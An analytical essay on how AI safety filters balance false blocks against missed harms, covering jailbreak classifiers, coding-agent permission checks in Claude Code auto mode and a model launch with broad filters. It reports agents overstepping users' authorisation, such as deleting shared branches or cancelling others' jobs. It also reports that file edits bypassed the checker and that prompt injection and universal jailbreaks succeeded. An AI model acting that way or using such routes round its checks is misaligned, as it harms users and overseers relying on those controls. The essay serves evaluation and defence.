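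The experiments by Kim and Kim and by Yuan and colleagues show that better training can reduce false refusals with little or no loss of safety. To find out whether that happened in a particular release, a researcher would have to give the old and new models the same harmful and harmless prompts and grade the answers under both the old and the new safety policy. If the new model gave more harmful answers only under the old policy, the company had changed its definition of harm. If it gave more under both, the company had accepted more harm by its own standards.

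The pattern across subjects would also help distinguish commercial pressure from better technique. Commercial pressure should reduce refusals most where paying customers complain, such as in programming, medicine and fiction, and should let models comply with more harmful requests where the victims aren't customers. Better technique should reduce false refusals without that pattern. The persuasion results don't look like a response to customers, since few businesses want help recruiting terrorists. More likely, the companies had a gap in their training and testing, which two of the three had nearly closed within months of FAR.AI's first report.

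The most direct evidence would come from the versions a company decided not to release. Developers usually train and compare several candidates before a launch. If a company rejected a candidate that answered fewer harmful requests because it also refused too many harmless ones, commercial pressure made the released model more permissive. If the released model answered the fewest harmful requests and refused the fewest harmless ones, training technique is enough to explain its behavior.

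## Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers and the limit on false blocks

Anthropic published results for an early version of its Constitutional Classifiers that it considered too strict to use. Companies rarely publish such results. The classifiers screen conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they run alongside the refusals trained into Claude. Their main purpose is to stop universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject. Anthropic expects that a non-expert would need dozens of detailed answers over weeks or months to make such a weapon, so a jailbreak that works on one question gives little help.

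*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) lists a low false-block rate among the system's design requirements, along with resistance to universal jailbreaks, moderate computing costs and the flexibility to cover new threats.

### Written rules and synthetic examples

The developers start with a "constitution", a written list of harmful and harmless kinds of content. The chemical-weapons version classes explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers for each category, and software translates and rephrases them to add variety. The developers then train the classifiers on these synthetic examples and on ordinary harmless conversations.

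The first system used two classifiers. The input classifier checked the user's request, and the output classifier checked Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful, and the system stopped the answer if the estimate passed a threshold. In an automated test, the system stopped the answer too late in 1.17% of jailbreak attempts.

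Including examples based on the list of harmless content also improved the classifiers' detection of jailbreaks by more than 40%. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry gives both high scores, so its operator has to raise the threshold to avoid blocking students' questions, which lets more weapons questions through.

### The prototype that refused 44% of traffic

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 of them actively participated, spending more than 3,000 hours, and none found a universal jailbreak. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its designers had set the thresholds to favor robustness, and Sharma and colleagues called the resulting refusal rates "impractically high".

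For the revised version, the researchers expanded the list of harmless content and used more varied training examples. To set new thresholds for the two classifiers, they tried many pairs, rejected those that exceeded their limits on false blocks, and kept the remaining pair that caught the most jailbreaks. The limits included an increase of at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and at most five points on OR-Bench, the over-refusal test by Cui and colleagues.

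A limit on false blocks differs from the threshold rule in the first section, which starts from how bad a miss is compared with a false block. The limit fixes the number of false blocks, and the miss rate then depends on how good the classifier is. If misses became ten times as harmful, the threshold rule would lower the threshold, but a fixed limit would leave it unchanged. Every limit still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is compared with a false block. If the threshold that just meets the limit is a 2% probability of harm, the operator is treating one miss as equal to 49 false blocks.

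The revised classifiers reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts to 4.4%, from 86% with only Claude's own refusal training. Refusals on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, which *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the research, describes as not statistically significant. Computing costs rose by 23.7%. This version covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the prototype's broader set of weapons, it refused about 1.74% of traffic.

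In February 2025, Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to jailbreak a system covering chemical weapons. The system withstood these attempts for five days. By the end of the week, four participants had obtained answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic first deployed the classifiers in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that they might be less robust than the ones the public had attacked, because they were smaller and had a lower target false-positive rate. The limit on false blocks may therefore have reduced protection in this first release.

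### Escalating instead of refusing

A year after the first paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the refusal rate and computing overhead had "limited the deployment viability" of the original system. Sharma and colleagues had presented the same figures as evidence that the system was practical. Anthropic had deployed a version in the meantime, so these drawbacks had not ruled out deployment, but its researchers had apparently become less willing to accept them.

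Anthropic first replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges Claude's answer together with the request that led to it. Some harmful answers look innocent when read without the request. The exchange classifier was more robust than the old pair but needed 50% more computing.

To reduce that cost, the researchers added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the larger one. The system refuses only if the larger classifier also finds the exchange harmful. The smaller classifier can therefore be strict, because most of its false alarms use a little extra computing but don't lead to a refusal.

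Suppose the first stage flags a share e of harmless requests, and the second stage blocks a share f of those. The overall false-block rate is then

e × f.

In the final system, the first stage escalated about 5.5% of all traffic, and the system refused 0.05%. Out of a million requests, it would escalate about 55,000 and refuse 500, whereas a first stage that refused everything it flagged would refuse all 55,000.

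The share of harmful requests caught is also the product of the two stages' catch rates, because the second stage cannot catch requests that the first one misses. For example, a low-compute classifier might catch 99% of harmful requests when it may flag 5.5% of traffic, but only 60% when it may flag 0.05%. If a second stage catches 95% of the harmful requests it receives, the two together catch 94%. The first classifier alone would catch 60% for about the same number of refusals.

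This design also lowers computing costs. In the first version, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one, and about 10% of traffic went on to the large one. The average cost per request was therefore about 43% (1/3 + 0.1) of what it would have been with the large classifier alone.

Google studied the same approach in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes a cascade with two thresholds. Only requests that score between the thresholds go to the classifier that uses more compute.

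An even higher rate of false alarms is tolerable when a flag doesn't interrupt the user. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check in which Claude, after answering, rates the conversation's priority for human review. At a 1% false-positive rate, this check flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had rated high priority. Refusing 1% of harmless requests would block at least 20 times as many of them as Anthropic's final blocking system does.

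### Probes on the model's internal activations

The last change was to replace the small first-stage classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes each token, it computes a large set of internal numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm:

p = σ(w · a + b),

where a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe costs almost nothing. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

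A single alarm can end an answer, so the researchers trained the probe to avoid isolated mistakes. They averaged its scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word alone would not trigger it, and heavily penalised confident alarms on harmless conversations. The probe still flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, which makes it better suited to escalating requests than to refusing them.

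When the probe escalates an exchange, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, examines it. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The two make different mistakes, and in tests the combination caught more jailbreaks than either alone.

Cunningham and colleagues compare the four designs in the table below. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

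| Design | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

The final design adds only about 1% to the cost of running Claude, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

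### Did the limit produce a better classifier?

The evidence mostly supports the hypothesis that pressure to avoid false blocks leads to better classifiers. Sharma and colleagues named limiting false blocks as a design constraint, and their revised version refused 1.74% of traffic, compared with 44% for the prototype. It also stopped more of the attacks written against the prototype, although nobody had tried to break the revised version directly. Raising the prototype's thresholds alone would have let more of those attacks succeed.

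Comparing the first two designs in the table also suggests that the exchange classifier is better. Cunningham and colleagues set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, and the exchange classifier had fewer than half as many vulnerabilities per attempt as the other.

These rates come from small counts, though. Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the first design, then two, five and one in the next three. If the final design were no better than the first, attackers would still have found at most one vulnerability about one time in eight. The three newer designs combined had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. Chance alone would produce that gap about one time in twenty. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions before testing the last two designs, and the four systems did not all protect the same Claude model.

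In the last step, refusals rose from 0.036% to 0.050% while computing costs fell by a factor of eight. By then the researchers seem to have cared more about reducing computing costs than about removing the last few refusals.

Anthropic also made false blocks less disruptive. *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* (September 2025) said that users could continue a blocked conversation by switching to Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that posed less risk. This fallback would have been useful even if the classifiers had not improved.

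### What the refusal rate leaves out

The size of the reported improvement depends on the starting point. In the table, which measures the designs more consistently, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. Anthropic describes the final 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%, but those two figures measure different things. The 0.38% was the rise in refusals across a sample of conversations, for a system that covered only chemical weapons, while the 0.05% is the share of individual queries refused by a system with broader coverage.

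The paper defines the 0.05% figure as the share of all production queries that the system refused, although Anthropic's post calls it the refusal rate "on harmless queries". Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so there must have been fewer false blocks than refusals. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how many fewer without knowing how many of the refusals were correct.

An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. If questions about biology and chemistry made up 1% of traffic and received all the refusals, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the system refused 5% of those questions. The 2025 classifiers also made mistakes unevenly, wrongly flagging 1.5% of the chemistry questions in a general knowledge test but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, so Sharma and colleagues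 expected the problem to shrink as models improved.

The low refusal rate was possible partly because the classifiers covered a narrow range of harms. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says they initially covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also said at the launch of Claude Opus 4 that the new safeguards were not meant to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or harms unrelated to these weapons. A filter that also had to recognise scams or hacking would receive many more borderline requests and might exceed the same limit on false blocks.

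Even for biological weapons, some traffic never reached the classifiers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude from May 2025 to April 2026. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging. A later review flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, all but 62 of them from Anthropic's own teams or deliberate safety tests. This gap could not have shown up in the refusal rates or the jailbreak tests.

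Anthropic also designed the tests, chose the questions and graded the answers. The attackers were outsiders with money to gain, which makes the results more convincing than those of a purely internal test. But experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, which the programme's participants had failed to do. Cunningham and colleagues disclose this in a footnote and report no such result for the final design.

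The published results also cannot show which protections Anthropic gave up because they would have blocked too much. Anthropic may have released models without a classifier for some other danger because none could meet the limit. The papers don't report how many more jailbreaks the final system would catch if it could refuse 0.5% of traffic instead of 0.05%, which would show how much protection Anthropic still gives up to meet the limit. Anthropic can change the limit, as it did in 2026 when it launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions deliberately blocked.

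## Automatic approval in coding agents

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can run commands on the user's computer, install packages and change online services, so a mistake may permanently delete work. Until August 2026, it asked for permission by default before editing a file or running most commands. When the action is harmless, this prompt is a mild false block, because work stops until the user approves.

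Users approved 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026. The article describes auto mode, a replacement in which a classifier makes most of the decisions. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most subscription plans in August, and its *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the normal starting mode for anyone using a recent version in a terminal.

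### Why people approve almost everything

If one in 1,000 actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all actions, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

But other evidence suggests that people stop reading the prompts. By August the approval rate had risen to 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude showed them before it started a task, so they were willing to say no.

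*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished program.

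Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Approval prompts can also be hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 31 of them the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script could contain anything. The user had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31.

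More approval prompts can make a coding agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that interrupts the user five times with one that interrupts hundreds of times. The second guard flags more of the dangerous actions, but by the three-hundredth prompt the user is likely to approve whatever appears.

According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had already turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Like the administrators who left firewalls in detection mode, users chose a setting that blocked almost nothing because the stricter one interrupted too much legitimate work.

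### How auto mode decides

Without a classifier check, auto mode lets Claude read and search files and do anything the user has specifically allowed, such as running a particular test. But it suspends very broad permissions, like a rule that allows any Python script, because they would let almost any command skip the classifier.

Claude can also edit files inside the project folder. Anthropic reasoned that programmers can review these edits through version control, which records every change to a project.

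Almost everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to approve something risky, or the results of commands, where an attacker could have planted misleading text. Without those results, if an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the ID in a list or made it up.

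The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised an action, which is harder than recognising that the action is risky. Two incidents at Anthropic involved actions that would have been fine if the user had meant them. In one, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and Claude tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer. In the other, a user said "cancel my job" and Claude chose the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to a colleague.

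The classifier has two stages, much like Anthropic's later jailbreak classifiers. The first gives a one-word verdict and has instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags an action, the second reasons through the same information before deciding.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude tries a safer way to continue, so a false block usually results in one retry. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

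### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real actions from its employees' use of Claude Code. The second was 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to do something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data somewhere it shouldn't go.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
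|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the first stage's false blocks, but it also allowed about 11% of the real dangerous actions that the first stage had caught.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases. If the classifier missed nine of them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they exclude dangerous actions that nobody noticed. The classifier may be worse at catching those.

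In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) hasn't given permission for a force-push, which can overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the classifier's instructions, but reported that the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

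Anthropic also tested a version that received only the agent's actions, without the user's messages. It had the lowest miss rate of any version tested but blocked things that users had plainly asked for, and Anthropic didn't adopt it. Like Coverity's decision to withhold its concurrency checks, this is direct evidence of a company accepting more misses to avoid disrupting legitimate work. The choice was reasonable if the stricter version would have driven users back to running Claude without checks.

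### When the second stage is worth having

Whether the second stage is worth its extra misses depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block, and on how rare dangerous actions are. Anthropic hasn't published the share of actions that are dangerous, so suppose it is 1 in 1,000. Of 1,000 actions, 999 are then harmless, and the second stage prevents

999 × (8.5% − 0.4%) ≈ 81 false blocks.

For the one dangerous action, it adds

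1 × (17% − 6.6%) ≈ 0.104 misses.

The second stage avoids about 780 false blocks for each additional miss it allows (81 / 0.104), so it is worth using only if a miss does less harm than about 780 false blocks. If a miss does more harm than that, the first stage should decide alone.

| Share of actions that are dangerous | Cost of a miss at which the second stage stops paying |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 77 false blocks |
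| 1 in 1,000 | 780 false blocks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7,800 false blocks |

Using both stages is better than having no classifier under much weaker conditions. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, the full system makes about 4.8 false blocks for each dangerous action it stops, so it is better than no classifier when a miss is worse than about five false blocks.

If a false block wastes 30 seconds, 780 of them waste six and a half hours. Wiping a company's production database would do far more harm than that delay, while deleting a file the user can easily recreate would do less. A single setting for every action is therefore a compromise. Anthropic has since added "hard denies" for actions such as sending secrets outside the company, which the classifier is meant never to approve, even at the user's request. This is a sensible way to be stricter where a miss would do the most harm.

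The calculation counts all misses as equally bad and all false blocks as equally annoying, and it leaves out computing costs. It also assumes error rates measured on Anthropic's employees apply to everyone else. The weakest input is the 10.4-point gap between the two miss rates, which amounts to five or six of the 52 cases. If the true gap were 5 points, the break-even figure would be about 1,600 instead of 780. If the gap were 20 points, the figure would be about 400.

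False blocks also become more disruptive as they accumulate, because the approval prompts return after 20 blocks. An agent doing only harmless work would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions with the first stage alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The limit therefore makes the case for the second stage stronger than it is in the simple calculation.

### The case for making it the default

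Before changing the default, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, but never ran that command.

The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused only six that it allowed. A second check by these testers would therefore have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

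Fatigue seems to explain part of the testers' poor performance. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. People can do much better in other settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Those who had to approve or reject each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the assigned task. They saw only 18 prompts, all in plain language, and seven of those were for actions that overreached. In Claude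 Code the prompts are more technical and far more numerous, and dangerous ones are rarer.

Yan also tested a design in which a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, but people blocked only 53.9% of them. So reducing the number of prompts from 18 to ten didn't make people noticeably better at blocking overreach, at least in a session with about two minutes of decisions.

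Anthropic's second piece of evidence came from real use in May and June 2026. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, all from users who had agreed to let it analyse their data. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

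These percentages cannot show which mode causes more harm overall, because Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then have occurred in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, reversing the ranking. Users also chose their own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand.

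Anthropic also reports that, on its Team and Enterprise plans, people who used auto mode shipped about 25% more pull requests. The most active programmers may have been the first to switch, so auto mode didn't necessarily cause the whole increase. But Vorwerck (2026) says in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default, an improvement with clear commercial value.

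### The average user as the standard

Anthropic asked whether auto mode was at least as safe as an average user clicking through prompts. This is a fair standard for a default setting, since most people keep the default, but it is a low one. A classifier that missed 80% of the planted commands would still have caught more of them than the testers did.

The comparison is less useful to someone who reads every prompt. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for a user who checked each action carefully. The company still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems. One engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and verifies each action himself when he works on such systems.

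The August announcement doesn't include an updated false-block rate. The 0.4% rate from March is for an earlier classifier that ran on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since then, Anthropic has strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that wrote artificial attacks to test it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says the drop came mainly from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. This could reduce misses without increasing false blocks, but without an updated false-block rate, outsiders can't tell whether the classifier improved or just became stricter.

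Anthropic has also tightened some rules and loosened others. It has added blocks on printing live passwords and on deleting a folder when the classifier cannot tell which folder the command refers to. Claude can clear the folder block by repeating the command with the folder's full name, so a false block causes little disruption. Over the same months, Anthropic stopped blocking direct changes to a project's main branch, as long as they pass the other checks.

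About 10% of sessions at Gusto included at least one block. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful and doesn't slow down legitimate work, but the figure doesn't support either claim unless somebody checks how many of the blocks were correct.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't keep them safe, but pointed out that 11% of the planted commands would still have run. Auto mode also has to resist prompt injection, in which text hidden in a file or web page hijacks the agent. None of 720 attempts succeeded in a test that Anthropic commissioned, but later that month wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, demonstrated successful attacks on a small sample.

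### Two independent tests

The first independent test of auto mode found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) built AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. Many of the requests were deliberately ambiguous. For example, a request might cover "stale" jobs across a range of ticket numbers when some of those jobs belonged to another person.

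Claude attempted 253 actions that would change something, 142 of them on targets outside the permitted set. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 permitted actions, or 20%.

One reason is that edits to project files skip the classifier. The test environment kept its records of jobs and stored files inside the project folder. When Claude couldn't find the usual command for removing something, it often edited the records directly, which had the same effect. These edits made up 93 of the 253 actions, and the 51 that were outside the permitted set all went through. Ji and colleagues don't think Claude was trying to evade the classifier, since it was using the tool available.

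This gap matters more when a project's files control real servers than in an ordinary software project, where editing a file doesn't delete anybody's data and version control can restore the old text. Anthropic now sends edits to certain sensitive files, such as Claude Code's own settings files, to the classifier, but most project edits still skip it.

Even on the actions it checked, the classifier was no better than chance at separating forbidden actions from permitted ones. It blocked 27 of 91 forbidden actions (30%) and 22 of 69 permitted ones (32%).

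For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran the same 128 tasks in November on newer versions of Claude Code and two products with similar automatic checks, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code.

| Product | Forbidden actions missed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
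| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Codex was the most permissive and Claude Code the strictest, but none of the three products blocked forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones. They differed mainly in how often they blocked actions of any kind. Each product checked only its own agent's actions, so the rows don't compare the checkers on identical cases.

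### A stronger model didn't help

Using a more capable model as the checker did not reduce misses in a test by Yang and colleagues. When they sent the recorded actions to a stronger model from the same company, Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35.

With the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, as the checker, Claude Code's misses fell from ten of 24 to one. The model had refused to give a verdict on every one of the 197 actions that reached the second stage, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the whole reduction came from refusals. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. An evaluator who measured only misses would have concluded that the stronger model was a much better checker.

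### Why the figures differ from Anthropic's

Ji and colleagues say their results don't contradict Anthropic's, because the two tests used very different actions. More than half of the actions in AmPermBench were forbidden, and the forbidden targets closely resembled the permitted ones. Most of what a programmer asks Claude to do is much easier to judge.

As with the jailbreak classifiers, the false-block rate can be low on average but high on difficult cases. Suppose 1% of harmless actions are as ambiguous as those in AmPermBench, and the classifier blocks 32% of these ambiguous actions. If it blocks 0.1% of the rest, its overall false-block rate is about 0.4%, the same as Anthropic's figure.

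The tests also define a miss differently. Someone at Anthropic had refused or flagged each of the 52 actions in the company's test. In AmPermBench, an answer key determined which targets were permitted. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask Claude to delete old files for a range of tickets when the answer key allowed it to delete only that user's own files. A careful human with the same information could have approved the same action.

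The 81% and 54% figures are therefore poor estimates of how often auto mode misses danger in daily use, but they show that it gives little protection when a request is vague and the agent guesses wrong. Anthropic's 17% figure could be too low for ordinary users, because its employees know the product well and may write clearer requests.

### Saying what the agent may touch

Yang and colleagues then added the missing rule to each request. One of these rules allowed the agent to delete only files that were in the development environment, belonged to a user named Alex and were part of the login software. The researchers gave the products' checkers the same recorded actions again.

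| Product | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The original-request figures differ slightly from the previous table because the checkers don't always give the same answer twice. The improvement is far larger than these differences, although the fall in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance. Both types of error fell, which changing the threshold could not have achieved. When the agents redid all 128 tasks with the rules included, none of them attempted a forbidden action.

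Beno (2026), who works for the company Agent Approve, found a similar result with a different method in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. Beno tested classifiers on 2,643 artificial agent actions, with and without examples of what each safety rule did and didn't cover. With the examples, all 23 models that could be compared caught more violations, and 21 of them also had fewer false positives. One model's catch rate rose from 89.3% to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%.

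Some misses remained even with clear rules. Codex rates how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run, it correctly gave 30 medium-risk actions a low authorisation rating but approved 16 of them anyway, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

Other misses came from hiding command results from the checker. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears only in an earlier result. In a separate experiment with several models, Yang and colleagues found that checkers with clear rules still missed 60% of forbidden job cancellations, compared with 4% when they could also read the earlier results. But showing checkers these results would remove some of the protection against planted text, which is why Anthropic hid them.

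The rules in Yang and colleagues' experiment came from the answer key, so they were always complete and correct. In practice the user would have to write them, or the agent would have to ask for them, which brings back some of the interruptions that auto mode removed. Yan's study gives some reason to doubt that people will settle these questions in advance. One group could set standing rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, but they chose "ask me each time" for 114 of their 140 rules. They then approved two thirds of the overreach they were asked about.

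## Claude Fable 5: a launch that blocked too much on purpose

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with classifiers that it knew would block many harmless requests. Fable 5 was the most capable model the company had offered to the public. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards and was available only to vetted organisations. The launch suggests that commercial pressure does not always make filters more permissive. Over the next five months, Anthropic tightened some of the filters and loosened others.

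| Date in 2026 | What happened | Effect on legitimate users |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Fable 5 with broad classifiers | A weaker model answers most biology questions and much security work |
| June 10 | Anthropic agrees to make a hidden safeguard visible | AI developers will know when it affects them |
| June 12 | The US government imposes export controls | Anthropic suspends the model for all users |
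| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with a stricter cybersecurity classifier | More false blocks in routine coding |
| August 7 | Anthropic announces a narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September 1 | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 | Around 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Claude Code |
| November | Anthropic releases Fable 5.2 | Much professional biology and security work still goes to a weaker model |

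### Why strict filters meant an earlier launch

Fable 5's classifiers covered three subjects at launch: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Developers who connected Fable 5 to their own software got a refusal unless they turned on this fallback, according to Anthropic's billing guide.

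At launch, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". With earlier models, it had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, but it no longer trusted that approach. In one test, its newest models outperformed specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, without any training for the task. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic had no classifier that could reliably separate the two uses, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote in August that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

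Broad blocking was also the better commercial choice. A delay would have kept the new model out of every session, while the classifiers kept it out of fewer than 5% of them. Falling back to Opus 4.8 made each false block less harmful, which justifies stricter blocking, just as a junk folder justifies a stricter spam filter. If an answer from Opus 4.8 leaves the user only a fifth as badly off as a refusal would, the 1% threshold in the first section's example drops to about 0.2%. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research teams, called the arrangement "the best product choice for users" in remarks quoted by TechSpot.

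Commercial pressure to launch early led Anthropic to use strict filters only because it had already ruled out launching with narrow ones. A company without that rule could have released the model on the same day and blocked almost nothing. Anthropic limited the risk it would accept for safety reasons, and it blocked harmless requests so that it could launch early within that limit.

### The safety margin

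In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic describes a "safety margin": probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A margin also helps against jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier gives a dangerous request a 70% probability of harm, and clever wording lowers this to 40%. The request would pass a filter that blocks at 50%, but not one that blocks at 10%. A jailbreak that lowers the score only slightly moves the request into the margin, where the filter still blocks it, even though most requests there are harmless.

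After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers use.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised attacks that test a client's defences, writing exploits | Block |
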